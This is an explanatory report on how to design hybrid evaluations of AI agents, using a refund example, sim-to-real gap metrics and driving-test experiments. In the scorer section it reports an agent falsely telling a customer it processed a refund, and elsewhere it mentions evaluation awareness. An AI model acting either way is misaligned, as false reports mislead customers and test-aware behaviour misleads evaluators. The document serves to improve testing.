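# Which parts of an AI agent evaluation must be real for its results to transfer

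## The parts of an agent test and the ways of mixing real and simulated ones

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by acting on other software. The model reads a request, chooses a step, sees the result and chooses the next step. It acts by calling tools, which are functions that the developers have made available to it, such as one that looks up an order. A tool call is a structured message that names the function and gives its input values. Ordinary code around the model executes the calls and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing that code and the model together.

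Developers usually test an agent before they give it real work, and they can rarely make every part of the test real. For example, a shop testing whether an agent pays refunds correctly could lose money on wrong refunds if the test used real payments. So the people who build the test keep some parts real and copy, record or simulate the rest, which makes it a hybrid evaluation. The test's conclusion transfers if it also holds in real use. The difference between a measurement in the test and the same measurement in real use is the sim-to-real gap, which the next section defines formally.

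### One refund, seven components

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents on cases like this one, with a product, price and policy taken from the test. A customer of an online shop has received a water bottle that cost $54.04 and wants her money back. The shop's written policy requires the agent to confirm her identity from her email address or her name and postcode, check that the order has arrived, state the details of the return and wait for a clear yes. The agent may send the refund only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on her account.

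The *task* is the request, the situation in which it arrives and the definition of success. Yao and colleagues reworded each request until the policy allowed exactly one outcome, which makes scoring easy, but real customers' requests are rarely that precise. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead uses short, vague instructions whose meaning the agent has to work out from the records it finds. The paper also stresses the starting situation, because the same instruction is harder to follow in a folder of ten mixed files than in a folder with one.

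The *user* is whoever the agent talks with. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways to fill a human role in a test: a real person, a replay of what a real person once did, a script, or another AI agent. In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer from an instruction that the agent never sees, which gives the customer's name, wishes and mood. Replay keeps a real customer's words, but it cannot supply answers to questions that the customer was not asked at the time.

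The *tool interface* is what the agent sees of a tool: its name, its description and the values it accepts. For the refund, the agent sees a function that takes an order number, a list of items and a payment method. Testers can copy the interface exactly from the live system even if there is no working tool behind it.

*Tool responses and state* count as one component because a tool's response depends on the state, meaning everything in the environment that an action can change and that later responses depend on. Once the return goes through, the order's status changes from "delivered" to "return requested", and a second attempt to return the same order should fail. State can also make one tool depend on another. In *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), a phone-assistant test, a text message fails while mobile service is off, and the agent cannot turn on mobile service while the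 phone is in low-battery mode. The agent has to discover both facts from error messages, so a canned reply of "success" would remove that problem from the test.

The *data* are the records themselves. τ-bench created its retail records, which cover 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, with code that a language model had largely written. A real shop's records would also contain duplicate accounts, misspelt names and orders edited by hand.

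*Consequences* are what happens outside the software. Stripe's guide *Refund and cancel payments* describes several for a refund. The money comes from the merchant's balance, and Stripe keeps the fee it charged on the original sale. The customer sees the credit about 5 to 10 business days later. If her bank rejects it, the money can take up to 30 days to return, and the merchant must find another way to pay her. With some bank debits, a customer can receive the money twice if her bank opens a dispute at the same time as the refund.

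The last part is the *scorer*, the procedure that turns what the agent did into a result. It may be a program that inspects the final state, a set of software tests, a model acting as judge, or a person. Banerjee, in *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents*, describes an agent that tells a customer "I have processed your refund" without having called the refund tool. A scorer that reads only the conversation would pass this agent. The τ-bench scorer passes an agent only if the final database is identical to the expected one and the agent's messages contain the required information, such as the amount. The τ-bench paper acknowledges that an agent can still pass if it issues a return without waiting for the customer to confirm. Anthropic sketches a refund test in which code checks that the refund went through, that the agent verified the customer's identity and that the amount stayed within $100,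 while a model judges empathy and clarity.

### Five ways to run the refund test

Designers combine these components in a few common ways. Driving engineers name such mixtures after the real part, as in software-, hardware- and vehicle-in-the-loop testing. In the first four designs below, the customer can be a person, a recording, a script or a model. "Exact repetition" means only that the environment responds the same way to the same actions from the same start. The agent itself usually varies from run to run, because language models pick their words partly at random.

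| Design | What is real | Main cost | Possible harm | Exact repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded mocks | Often the tool interface | Writing the rules and keeping them current | None outside the test | Yes |
| Tools emulated by a model | Often the tool interface | Model calls for the tool responses | None outside the test | Only with saved responses |
| Sandbox | The software and how its state behaves | Installing, filling and resetting it | Little, while the isolation holds | Mostly, from a saved start |
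| Real service, invented accounts | The provider's interface and some of the software behind it | Accounts, missing features, clean-up | Stray emails, altered live settings | In part |
| Staged deployment | Everything the stage permits | Staff time, slow results, mistakes | Wrong payments to real people | No |

A mocked tool gives responses that somebody wrote or coded in advance. The simplest is a fixed reply. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolkit for building agents, can intercept a call before it reaches the real tool. In an example from ADK's *Environment simulation for evaluations*, the payment tool answers every call with the error "Payment declined." The tester can also make a tool fail on a fifth of calls, fix the random seed so that the failures recur in the next run, or add a delay of up to two minutes. The τ-bench tools are fuller mocks, written as short Python functions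 that read and write a small database and enforce some of the shop's rules. *T1-Bench* (2026) similarly uses a simulated customer, fixed datasets and executable tools. Runs with mocked tools are cheap and nobody can lose money, but a mock contains only what its author thought of. For example, the τ-bench return function changes an order's status but doesn't simulate a bank that could send the refund back.

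An emulated tool saves the author that work, because a language model generates each response as the agent calls the tool. In ADK's version, the model first uses the descriptions of all the tools to infer how they depend on one another, for instance that looking up an order requires the number produced when the order was created. The simulator then keeps a list of everything the agent has created, and looking up an order that never existed returns a "not found" error. For the refund test, somebody supplies the tool descriptions and perhaps a sample of the shop's database, and the model generates the rest. Emulation is attractive because it is fast. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) puts an evaluation with ToolEmu, an early system of this kind covering 311 tools, at about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours with real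 sandboxes. However, the shop's rules now exist only in the emulator's guesses, which can differ between runs.

In a sandbox, the agent works on real software that is cut off from the outside world. The refund test might run on WooCommerce, an open-source web shop that the Tool Decathlon runs locally in place of the commercial service Shopify. A script fills the shop with customers and orders before each run, and the tester deletes the copy afterwards. The order pages, error messages and odd defaults are real, but the customers are invented and no money moves. Most of the work comes before the first run. Li, Zhao and colleagues then needed about 70 minutes to take one agent through all 108 of their tasks, ten at a time, on a machine with 16 processors.

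A tester can also invent only the accounts and let the provider run the software. Stripe's *Sandboxes* describes such an environment for payments, which Stripe runs and calls a "sandbox". A developer can create one with a single command and no registration. The agent sends its refund request to Stripe with a test key instead of a live one, for a purchase on a made-up card. According to Stripe's *Testing use cases*, no card network processes the payment, the identity-checking product performs no checks, and by default customers get no emails.

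So the interface is real, but test transactions have no effect outside Stripe. This exposes the agent to behaviour that few people would think to code into a mock. For example, a newly created record may be missing from Stripe's search results for a while, and an agent that responds by creating it again makes a duplicate. However, the tests are not fully isolated. One test can leave traces on a test card that affect the next, and an older version of the test environment shares some settings with the live shop, so a careless change there can affect real customers.

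This design takes much more work with other services. Li, Zhao and colleagues worked out that a believable Gmail inbox would need hundreds of registered Google accounts and a reset before every run. Business software is easier to fill with data, and *CRMArena-Pro* (2025) loads synthetic customer records into a real installation of Salesforce, a widely used customer-management system. *C-World* (2026) has a mode in which agents make live calls to real services while a controller adds timeouts and other disruptions.

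Staged deployment releases an agent into real use in steps, with more users, permissions or autonomy at each step. In the shop, the agent might at first only draft refunds for an employee to approve, then pay small refunds without approval for a few customers, then larger ones for everybody. The customers are real, and so is the money once a refund goes out. Before staged deployment, the shop could run the agent in shadow operation, where it proposes actions that nobody carries out.

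Mistakes are real too, and a shop cannot reset them. Stripe lets merchants cancel some card refunds, but only for a short time and only by hand from its control panel. After that, the shop has to ask the customer to return the money. Wang and colleagues note more generally that a correction in a live system is another action with its own consequences, and the original action stays on the record. Live tests are also slow. Anthropic says that comparing two versions on live customers takes days or weeks, and that monitoring of live systems lacks a known right answer to grade against. So when everything else in the refund test becomes real, the scorer often gets worse, because nobody has prepared the correct final database for a new customer.

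### Why "realistic" is not one scale

The five designs don't fit on a single scale from fake to real, because the user can be real or simulated as well as the software. Li, Fung and colleagues order environments roughly by how real they are, from recorded logs through emulated tools and sandboxes to live systems. That is a reasonable way to order the software, but it leaves out the user, and none of the other five properties they use to classify tests records whether the user is a person.

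The refund test could be built in two ways. In one version, the agent works in a real installation of the shop software while a language model plays the customer. In the other, the test replays the opening messages that real customers sent last month, and an emulator makes up every tool response. The first version could expose an agent that mishandles the software's error messages but might miss one that cannot cope with a customer who forgets her order number and changes her mind. The second could expose the agent that fails with the customer but might miss the one that mishandles errors. Neither version is the more realistic test. Wang and colleagues write that their four ways to fill a human role "are not a realism ladder", and they treat the realism of the participants and that of the world as settings that can vary independently.

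Published tests also mix realistic and unrealistic parts. Li, Zhao and colleagues compare 15 of them and record separately whether the software is real and whether the instructions are as vague as those of real users. By their account, MCPMark has real software but over-detailed instructions, while GAIA2, a test of everyday phone tasks, has suitably vague instructions but an artificial environment. A single component can also be realistic in some respects but not others. A refund tool, for example, could return perfectly formatted responses but apply the wrong returns policy. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, shows that the meaning of "fidelity" depends on the type of environment. For environments built from explicit rules, it mostly refers to task logic, and for those generated by a neural network, it refers to appearance and physical behaviour.

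Simulated parts can also matter because they can reveal to a model that it is being tested. A model's ability or tendency to recognise this is called evaluation awareness, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would with real customers.

### Four conclusions a test may support

How much any of this matters depends on what the shop wants to learn. It may want the *success level in real use*, for example that the agent will handle 85% of refund requests correctly. Even this has two readings, since 85% on average could mean an agent that always fails on the same few requests or one that fails now and then on all of them. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent attempts at the same task. If it succeeded in *c* out of *n* trials, the estimate for that task is

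$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

which they then average over tasks. An agent that managed the water-bottle refund in 9 trials out of 10 gets 84/120, or 70%, for three in a row.

A shop choosing between two agents only needs the test to get their *ranking* right. Suppose the agents score 80% and 70% in the test, but 60% and 50% with real customers. The test overestimated both scores by 20 points, but it ranked the agents correctly.

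A security team may care about the *existence of a failure*, such as whether anybody can talk the agent into sending a refund to a stranger's gift card. One run that produces the failure is enough, provided the same thing could happen in the real shop. The customer in that run can behave as oddly as the testers like, because the claim is only that the failure is possible. Finding no failure is much weaker evidence, because the testers may not have found the right words.

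*How often a failure will occur* is the hardest of the four to establish. If the agent pays the wrong person once in 2,000 requests on average, a test of 2,000 independent requests has about a 37% chance of missing the problem. The requests must also resemble the real mix. If testers make half of their cases deliberately awkward, the failure rate they measure applies only to their test set. To forecast the real rate, they need to know how common each kind of case is among the shop's customers.

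## How an unrealistic part changes a test's conclusion

Before asking which part of a test causes trouble, one needs a measure of how far the test is from real use. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, borrow one from robotics. For an agent $\pi$, they define the sim-to-real gap as

$$G(\pi) = \psi_s(\pi) - \psi_r(\pi),$$

where $\psi_s$ is a measure such as the success rate in the simulated environment and $\psi_r$ is the same measure in the real one. If the refund agent handles 80% of requests correctly in the test and 65% with real customers, the gap is 15 percentage points. A positive gap in a success rate means that the test overstates the agent's ability. For an error rate the sign flips.

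The definition requires the same measure in the test and in real use. This is hard because the shop has no prepared answers to score the agent against when it serves new customers. If the shop counts complaints or asks employees to read transcripts instead, the difference between the two percentages reflects both a change in the agent's behaviour and a change in how strictly it was scored.

### Four places where test and reality can differ

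Liu and colleagues sort the causes of the gap with a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step:

$$\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{R}, \gamma).$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible states and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. $\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ is the probability of reaching state $s_{t+1}$ after taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. $\mathcal{R}$ is the reward, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The agent rarely sees the whole state, so its observations matter too. The test and real use are separate decision processes of this kind, and they can differ in observations, actions, transitions and rewards.

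An *observation gap* is a difference between what the agent reads in the test and what it reads in real use. Liu and colleagues list typing errors, irrelevant context, other languages and faulty speech transcripts. In the shop, a customer might misspell the product's name, or two accounts might share one email address. The gap can come from the user, the data or the wording of the tool interface.

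An *action gap* concerns what the agent can do. A robot's motors may respond late or imprecisely. For a language-model agent, the gap comes from the tool interface, because there may be more tools in live use than in the test, and they may be more confusing. The refund test might offer one refund function, while the shop's real system has three with similar names, one of them obsolete.

In a *transition gap*, the same action has a different result in the test than in deployment. Simulated tools usually respond immediately and correctly, but real ones sometimes time out, fail halfway or return incomplete data. This gap mainly involves tool responses and state. It also involves consequences that affect the agent later, such as a bank rejecting a refund.

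A *reward gap* means that the test rewards something other than what the shop wants. Liu and colleagues' main example is a test that scores only whether the outcome is correct, ignoring time and cost. An agent that needs forty tool calls to issue one refund could still get full marks. The scorer, the consequences and the task's definition of success can all affect this gap.

The parts of a test match the seven components only loosely. For instance, what the user writes belongs under observation, while how she reacts to the agent's questions belongs under transition. The mix of easy and awkward requests affects the success rate but has no obvious place among the components.

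### What happened when only the user's language changed

Liu and colleagues illustrate the observation gap with an experiment from *Lost in Execution* (Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues, 2026). The experiment adapts the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, an English test in which a model has to choose a function and fill in its parameter values. Luo and colleagues translated the users' requests into Chinese, Hindi and Igbo but left the function names, parameter names and tool descriptions in English. The error rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 13.5% in English to 28.5% in Chinese. For Qwen3-Next-80B, a Chinese open-weight model, it rose from 5.5% to 46.5%.

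In most cases the models had interpreted the request correctly. If a user asks in Chinese about the weather in New York, a model may pick the right function but enter the city's Chinese name where the interface expects the English one. Luo and colleagues tested this explanation with partly translated requests that kept the parameter values in English. Most of the mismatches disappeared, and some models did at least as well as in English. But models seldom copied Igbo words into the call, and a larger share of their errors in Igbo came from misinterpreting the request.

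The change of language also changed the models' ranking. In English, IBM's Granite 4.0-H-Small had the lowest error rate (4.0%) of the five models that Liu and colleagues list, and GPT-5 came fourth. In Chinese, GPT-5 had the lowest error rate, and Granite's was 40.5%. A company with Chinese-speaking customers that relied on the English test would have picked a model with an error rate 12 percentage points higher than GPT-5's.

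How much of this would recur in a live system depends on the tools. The scorer required an exact match with the expected value, and nobody executed the calls. Some real weather services accept Chinese city names, so a call that the scorer marked wrong would have worked with them.

### From a difference to a changed verdict

An unrealistic part does harm only if it changes how the system behaves and the changed behaviour changes the test's verdict. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) describe this causal chain in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a survey of 235 studies, and want evidence for each link. For example, better camera images in a driving simulator may leave the car's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error can change the verdict when the car is close to a braking threshold.

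In the refund test, invented customer names are probably harmless, because the agent does the same thing whatever the name. A simulated refund tool that never times out is more dangerous. If the live tool times out on its first call, the agent has to do something the test never required. It still passes if it checks the order's status before trying again, but it fails if it tries again without checking and pays twice. Whether anybody notices the second payment depends on whether the scorer checks the payments or only the conversation.

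The same difference can therefore matter in one test and hardly at all in another. *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) translated the conversations of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, into Mandarin and four Southeast Asian languages, but left the tools, policies and records in English. Average success fell only from 0.62 to 0.61, whereas a similar change more than doubled GPT-5's errors in Luo and colleagues' test. The models and tasks differ, but a plausible reason is that agents in τ²-bench can correct themselves after seeing an error message, and scoring depends mainly on the final state rather than the exact wording of one call.

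Making part of a test more realistic does not always make the test more valid, contrary to a common assumption. The change gains nothing if the unrealistic part did not affect the test's conclusion, and it can make the estimate worse if it removes an error that was cancelling another. Suppose an agent succeeds with 60% of real customers. In the test, a simulated customer who is more confused than real ones lowers its success rate by 10 percentage points, and simulated tools that never fail raise it by 10, so the test result is also 60%. If the builders now connect the real tools, the result falls to 50%, which is less accurate even though the test is more realistic. The earlier match was luck and would probably not have held for another agent.

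Lambertenghi and colleagues find no proof in the driving literature that greater fidelity always makes conclusions more reliable, and they suggest asking how much fidelity a particular decision needs. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) take this view for robot arms in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*. They wanted to know which control program was better, so they built simulators that are only "realistic enough" for the scores to correlate well with real performance. Somebody who needs the exact success rate would need more than that. Real parts still have the advantage that nobody has to guess in advance which of their properties matter.

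### Wrong verdicts on single cases

A team can look for changed verdicts by running the same cases in both environments. Here are invented results for 100 refund requests:

| | Succeeds in real use | Fails in real use |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes the test** | 60 | 20 (false confidence) |
| **Fails the test** | 5 (false alarm) | 15 |

The success rate is 80% in the test and 65% in real use. The gap is the number of false-confidence errors minus the number of false alarms, divided by the number of requests, which is (20 − 5)/100, or 15 percentage points. A gap of zero therefore doesn't prove that the test and real use agree on each request. With 15 errors of each kind, the gap would be zero, but the test would be wrong about 30 of the 100 requests.

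The useful percentage depends on who is using the result. The shop wants to know how far it can trust a pass, and 20 of the 80 passes (25%) failed with real customers. A security team wants to know how many real failures the test missed, which was 20 of 35 (57%). Lambertenghi and colleagues ask researchers to report both kinds of error. A stricter pass mark reduces false confidence, but it can make a team spend time on failures that exist only in the simulator.

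Some disagreement between the test and reality comes from chance. An agent with an independent 80% chance of success on every attempt would get different verdicts on 32% of requests even if the test copied reality perfectly. To measure how much disagreement comes from chance, a team should also run the test twice and compare the results. Chance alone would produce about as many false alarms as cases of false confidence, so 20 of one and 5 of the other still points to a real difference.

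### Levels and rankings across several agents

Researchers who compare several agents often summarise the agreement with the Pearson correlation. For $N$ agents with simulated scores $S_i$ and real scores $R_i$, whose averages are $\bar S$ and $\bar R$, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)(R_i-\bar R)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2 \, \sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}}.$$

The Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores ranges from −1 to 1. It is 1 when the scores, plotted against each other, fall exactly on a rising straight line, even if the simulated scores don't equal the real ones. A test can therefore overstate every score by 20 points and still have a perfect correlation.

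Li, Hsu and colleagues point out two other weaknesses. The correlation drops if the simulated scores rise along a curve, even when the ranking is perfect. And if all the agents do about equally well in reality, small random differences can change $r$ drastically. They therefore also report the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For a pair of agents $i$ and $j$, let

$$V_{ij} = |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(S_i < S_j) \neq (R_i < R_j)\big].$$

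The bracketed term is 1 if the simulator puts the pair in the wrong order and 0 otherwise, so a mistake counts for as much as the two agents really differ. MMRV takes each agent's worst mistake and averages over the agents:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j} V_{ij}.$$

A lower value is better, and 0 means that the order is right. An invented example with three agents shows what good values can hide:

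| Agent | Real success | Simulated success | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.85 | +0.25 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 |

Here $r$ is about 0.93. The only misranked pair is A and B, whose real scores differ by 0.10, so MMRV is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0)/3, or about 0.067. Both values look good, yet the test puts the wrong agent first and overstates all three agents' scores. The correlation is high mostly because the simulator correctly scores C well below A and B, and without C it would be −1.

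Score levels need a separate measure. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which tests surgical robots in a simulator, also reports the mean bias error, the average of $S_i - R_i$. For the three agents in this example, it is about 18 points. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, prefers a form of the intraclass correlation that requires the values to agree, not only their order. Here it is about 0.66, well below the Pearson value.

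A buyer may care most about how much performance they lose by choosing the test's winner. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) shows that, with $K$ candidates and a single winner in the test, the loss is at most $K \times \text{MMRV}/2$. If the winner isn't truly the best agent, the simulator has misranked those two agents, so the loss enters the sum used to calculate MMRV at least twice. For the three agents, the limit is 3 × 0.067/2 = 0.10, exactly what the buyer loses by taking B. If agents tie for first place in the test, the limit doubles. A correlation gives a much weaker guarantee. In one comparison of four robot control programs, a correlation of 0.971 was compatible with a loss of about 30 points, while an MMRV of 0.014 limited the loss to under 6.

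All these numbers are unreliable when there are few agents. *H2RBench* (2026), a robot benchmark with four methods per task, pools 16 method-task pairs before computing correlations, because rankings of only four methods are unstable. But pooling can produce a high correlation just because some tasks are hard in both environments, even if the simulator's scores don't separate better methods from worse ones.

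### Changing one part at a time

These measures show that a test is wrong but not which part is responsible. Researchers can try to find that part with a swap experiment, in which they change one component from simulated to real and keep the rest the same. Luo and colleagues' translations are close to a swap experiment because the tools and the scorer stayed the same.

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested the four sources of the gap by adding realistic disturbances to 199 short tool-calling tasks, one kind at a time. Across 21 models, noisy text lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. Confusing extra tools mostly lowered it by 10 to 20 points, failing tool calls by about 30, and misleading information about a tool's speed or price by about 40. Larger models were not reliably more robust, but the study included no open model above 32 billion parameters and only one closed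 model, OpenAI's o4-mini, from 2025.

These figures don't rank which parts must be real. To compare models fairly, Zhou and colleagues made the first tool call fail in every run. If that call failed for 2% of a shop's requests and the agent reacted in the same way, the loss would be about 0.6 points instead of 30. The disturbances come from published bug reports and studies, which show that such failures happen but not how often. The paper lists the 40 points under "reward", but the researchers changed the names and descriptions of tools. These belong to the tool interface, so the 40 points don't measure the effect of an unrealistic scorer.

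Holding everything else fixed is also difficult. Nguyen and colleagues then translated only the tool descriptions, which gave an average success of 0.55, and then everything, including policies and records, which gave 0.51. The tools-only version ran with two agents instead of three, so its average isn't directly comparable. Translating the conversation may also have changed how the simulated customer behaved. Nobody translated the policies and records alone, so the results can't show whether the last few points of difference came from them or from the combination.

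Combinations are the main limit of single swaps. Suppose a shop could run its refund test in four versions, with these invented success rates:

| | Simulated tools | Real tools |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated users** | 80% | 70% |
| **Real users** | 72% | 50% |

Switching the fully simulated test to real tools lowers the score by 10 points, and switching it to real users lowers the score by 8. A team that tested each change separately would expect to lose 18 points from making both, but the actual loss is 30. The extra 12 points are lost only when both the tools and the users are real. For example, if a real tool returns an unclear error, the agent can ask a simulated customer for her order number, which she always knows. If a real customer has forgotten the number, the agent can find the order from her email address, which always works with a simulated tool. When both are real, the customer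 may have forgotten the number and the email search may also fail.

Multiplying the effects instead of adding them hardly helps, since 80% × (70/80) × (72/80) is 63%. Caban also uses multiplication, to estimate how much of a test's validity remains after errors in the tasks, the simulated user and the scorer. A test that keeps 70%, 80% and 75% at these stages would keep at most 42% overall. Caban calls this a heuristic that assumes independent errors, and warns that it is too optimistic when models from one provider create the tasks, simulate the user and score the results, and share the same biases.

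How much of the gap each part seems to cause also depends on where the experiment starts. If everything is real at first, simulating the tools raises the score from 50% to 72%, so the tools seem responsible for 22 points instead of 10. Simulating the users instead raises it from 50% to 70%, so the users seem responsible for 20 points instead of 8. These two effects add up to 42 points, which is more than the whole gap.

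*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) describes the same problem in bank forecasts. Replacing the inputs one after another accounts for the whole difference, but each input's share depends on the order. One solution is the Shapley value, which averages a component's effect over all possible orders. Making the tools real lowers the score by 10 points if it is done first and by 22 if it is done last, so their share is 16. The users' share is (8 + 20)/2 = 14, and the two shares add up to the full 30-point drop. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses this method to explain drops in the performance of machine-learning models, and notes that a change gets a share of zero if it makes no difference in any combination. However, the shares don't predict the result of any particular swap, and no single change in the table moves the score by 16 or 14 points.

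The calculation also requires testing every combination, which for seven components means 128 versions of the test. Some of these are impossible, since real money cannot move through a mocked payment tool. Even with only four versions and 200 independent runs of each, the margin of error on the 12-point interaction is about 13 points either way, so the shop could not distinguish it from zero. Lambertenghi and colleagues still call for experiments that vary differences both one at a time and together, because only these can show whether effects amplify or cancel one another.

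A team that can afford to change only one part should start from the test it would otherwise use. If everything in that test is simulated, switching to real tools would reveal 10 of the missing 30 points. If the shop already runs a pilot with real users and real tools, mocking the tools to save money would hide 22 points.

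## Driving experiments that make one part real at a time

Automated driving offers some of the clearest swap experiments, because engineers can run the same driving program in a simulated car and a physical one, on copies of the same track with the obstacles in the same places. The driving program serves as the agent and observes the road through sensors such as cameras and lidar, which measures distances with light. Scoring is also easier than for a customer conversation, since a car that hits an obstacle has clearly failed.

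*A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual parts of a driving program. Perception finds lanes and obstacles in the sensor data and works out where the car is. Planning chooses a path, and control turns it into steering and braking commands. Those commands go to an electronic control unit, a small computer in the car. A test can simulate the sensor data, the control unit, the car's motion or the surroundings, and keep the rest real.

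### What is real in each kind of test

In *software-in-the-loop* testing, the only physical part is the computer that runs the simulation. The simulator draws the camera images, the driving program responds with steering and throttle commands, and a physics engine calculates where the car goes next. The "loop" is this cycle of sensing, acting and sensing the result.

*Hardware-in-the-loop* testing adds the real control computer. Engineers put this electronic control unit on a bench, feed it simulated signals, and check whether it finishes its calculations in time. Delays in the unit would not show up in tests run on a faster desktop computer.

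In *vehicle-in-the-loop* testing, a physical car moves, but the program steers by simulated sensor data. A tracking system measures the car's position and passes it to the simulator, which draws what the camera would see from there. The car may brake hard on an empty test ground for a simulated pedestrian. *Mixed reality* also uses a moving physical car, but adds virtual objects to its real sensor data, so the program receives images of the real floor and lighting with a virtual obstacle in front.

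| Test | Control computer | Car's motion | Sensor data | Obstacles and traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | Stand-in | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Real | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Varies | Real | Simulated | Simulated |
| Mixed reality | Varies | Real | Real, with virtual objects added | Partly or wholly virtual |
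| Real driving | Normally real | Real | Real | Real |

Authors don't use these labels consistently. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) uses "hardware-in-the-loop" for driving a physical car on a real track, and *Open-Source Autonomous Driving System Analysis* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it for research with full-size electric cars. Both are real driving under the definitions above, so anyone comparing "hardware-in-the-loop" results from several papers may be comparing a circuit board on a desk with a car on a road.

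Listing which parts of a test are real is safer than giving the whole test one label. *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* (Steimle, Weber and Maurer, 2021) describes a test bench by ten functions, including scenery, moving objects, weather, sensors, vehicle motion and the driver's behaviour, and marks each as real, emulated or simulated. "Emulated" here means a physical stand-in, such as a car-shaped balloon, and is unrelated to emulated tools, whose responses are generated by a model.

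### An early comparison of a model car with its digital twin

Stocco and colleagues drove a one-sixteenth-scale car around an 11-metre track and compared it with its digital twin, a simulated copy of the same car and track. They tested three neural networks that steer from camera images. The networks only had to keep the car in its lane, with no obstacles or traffic.

In normal conditions, every network drove 50 laps without leaving the track, and the distributions of steering commands were statistically indistinguishable between the simulator and the physical car. But the cars' positions in the lane differed, and the physical car took a rougher path with more corrections. Comparing only the steering commands would have suggested that the simulator matched reality.

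The researchers then disturbed the camera images in 642 one-lap runs, half of them simulated. Some runs used corruptions such as blur, fog or low contrast. Others used adversarial attacks, which are small calculated changes to an image that push the steering to one side. The researchers scored the severity of each run based on whether the car left the track, whether it recovered and how early it happened.

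With the corruptions, the physical and simulated cars scored the same in 165 of 285 pairs of runs (58%). The physical car did worse in 76 pairs and the simulated car in 44. With the attacks, the simulated car did worse in 16 of 36 pairs, and the physical car never did worse. The simulator therefore tended to understate the danger of the corruptions and overstate that of the attacks, so no single correction to its scores would have fixed both errors.

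False confidence was also common. The physical car failed 25 (29%) of the 86 disturbed runs that the simulated car completed. Stocco and colleagues estimated each network's uncertainty by having it predict the steering angle many times with random parts of the network switched off, then measuring the spread of the predictions. Repeating only the more uncertain successes on the physical track would have exposed 21 of the 25 failures in 42 runs instead of 86.

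The experiment cannot show which unrealistic part caused the differences. The researchers trained one copy of each network on simulated images and another on real ones, so every comparison changed the network as well as the environment. They suggest that noisy images and delays in the car's mechanical parts made its path rougher, but they didn't measure either effect separately.

### One model car in four kinds of test

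In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) went further by running the same driving programs in software-in-the-loop, vehicle-in-the-loop, mixed-reality and real tests. They again used a small car with a digital twin. The car carried a camera and a lidar-type depth sensor with a 5-metre range, and a motion-capture system tracked its position to within a millimetre.

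They compared two kinds of driving program. The *end-to-end* program is a single neural network that turns a camera image directly into driving commands. They trained it on 50 laps of real driving in one room, which gave almost 180,000 images after mirroring. The *modular* program uses the depth sensor instead. It groups the measured points into obstacles, plans a path around them and follows that path with a separate controller.

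The experiments used three scenarios. In the easy one, two obstacles stood on straight stretches where the car could see them early. In the hard one, the first obstacle stood on a bend and the second just after it. In the third, the car drove in an unfamiliar room with a busier background, a different floor colour and thinner lane markings. The researchers did not use vehicle-in-the-loop testing in the third scenario because they expected the new room to affect mainly perception.

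For mixed reality, the software overlaid a virtual obstacle on the live camera image. For the depth sensor, it used the nearer of the real and virtual readings at each pixel, so a virtual obstacle could hide what was behind it. The table gives the number of runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left the lane.

| Program and scenario | Real | Mixed reality | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Software-in-the-loop |
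|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 |

Software-in-the-loop testing gave both kinds of wrong verdict on the same end-to-end program. It failed the program in the hard scenario, although the program drove perfectly in reality. In the new room, it passed the program in all three runs, although the real car left the lane every time. These errors did not appear in the easy scenario, because every program passed every kind of test.

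The researchers also measured how closely each path followed the real one, using the Fréchet distance. For two paths $P$ and $Q$, it is

$$F(P,Q) = \inf_{\alpha,\beta}\ \max_{t \in [0,1]} \lVert P(\alpha(t)) - Q(\beta(t)) \rVert,$$

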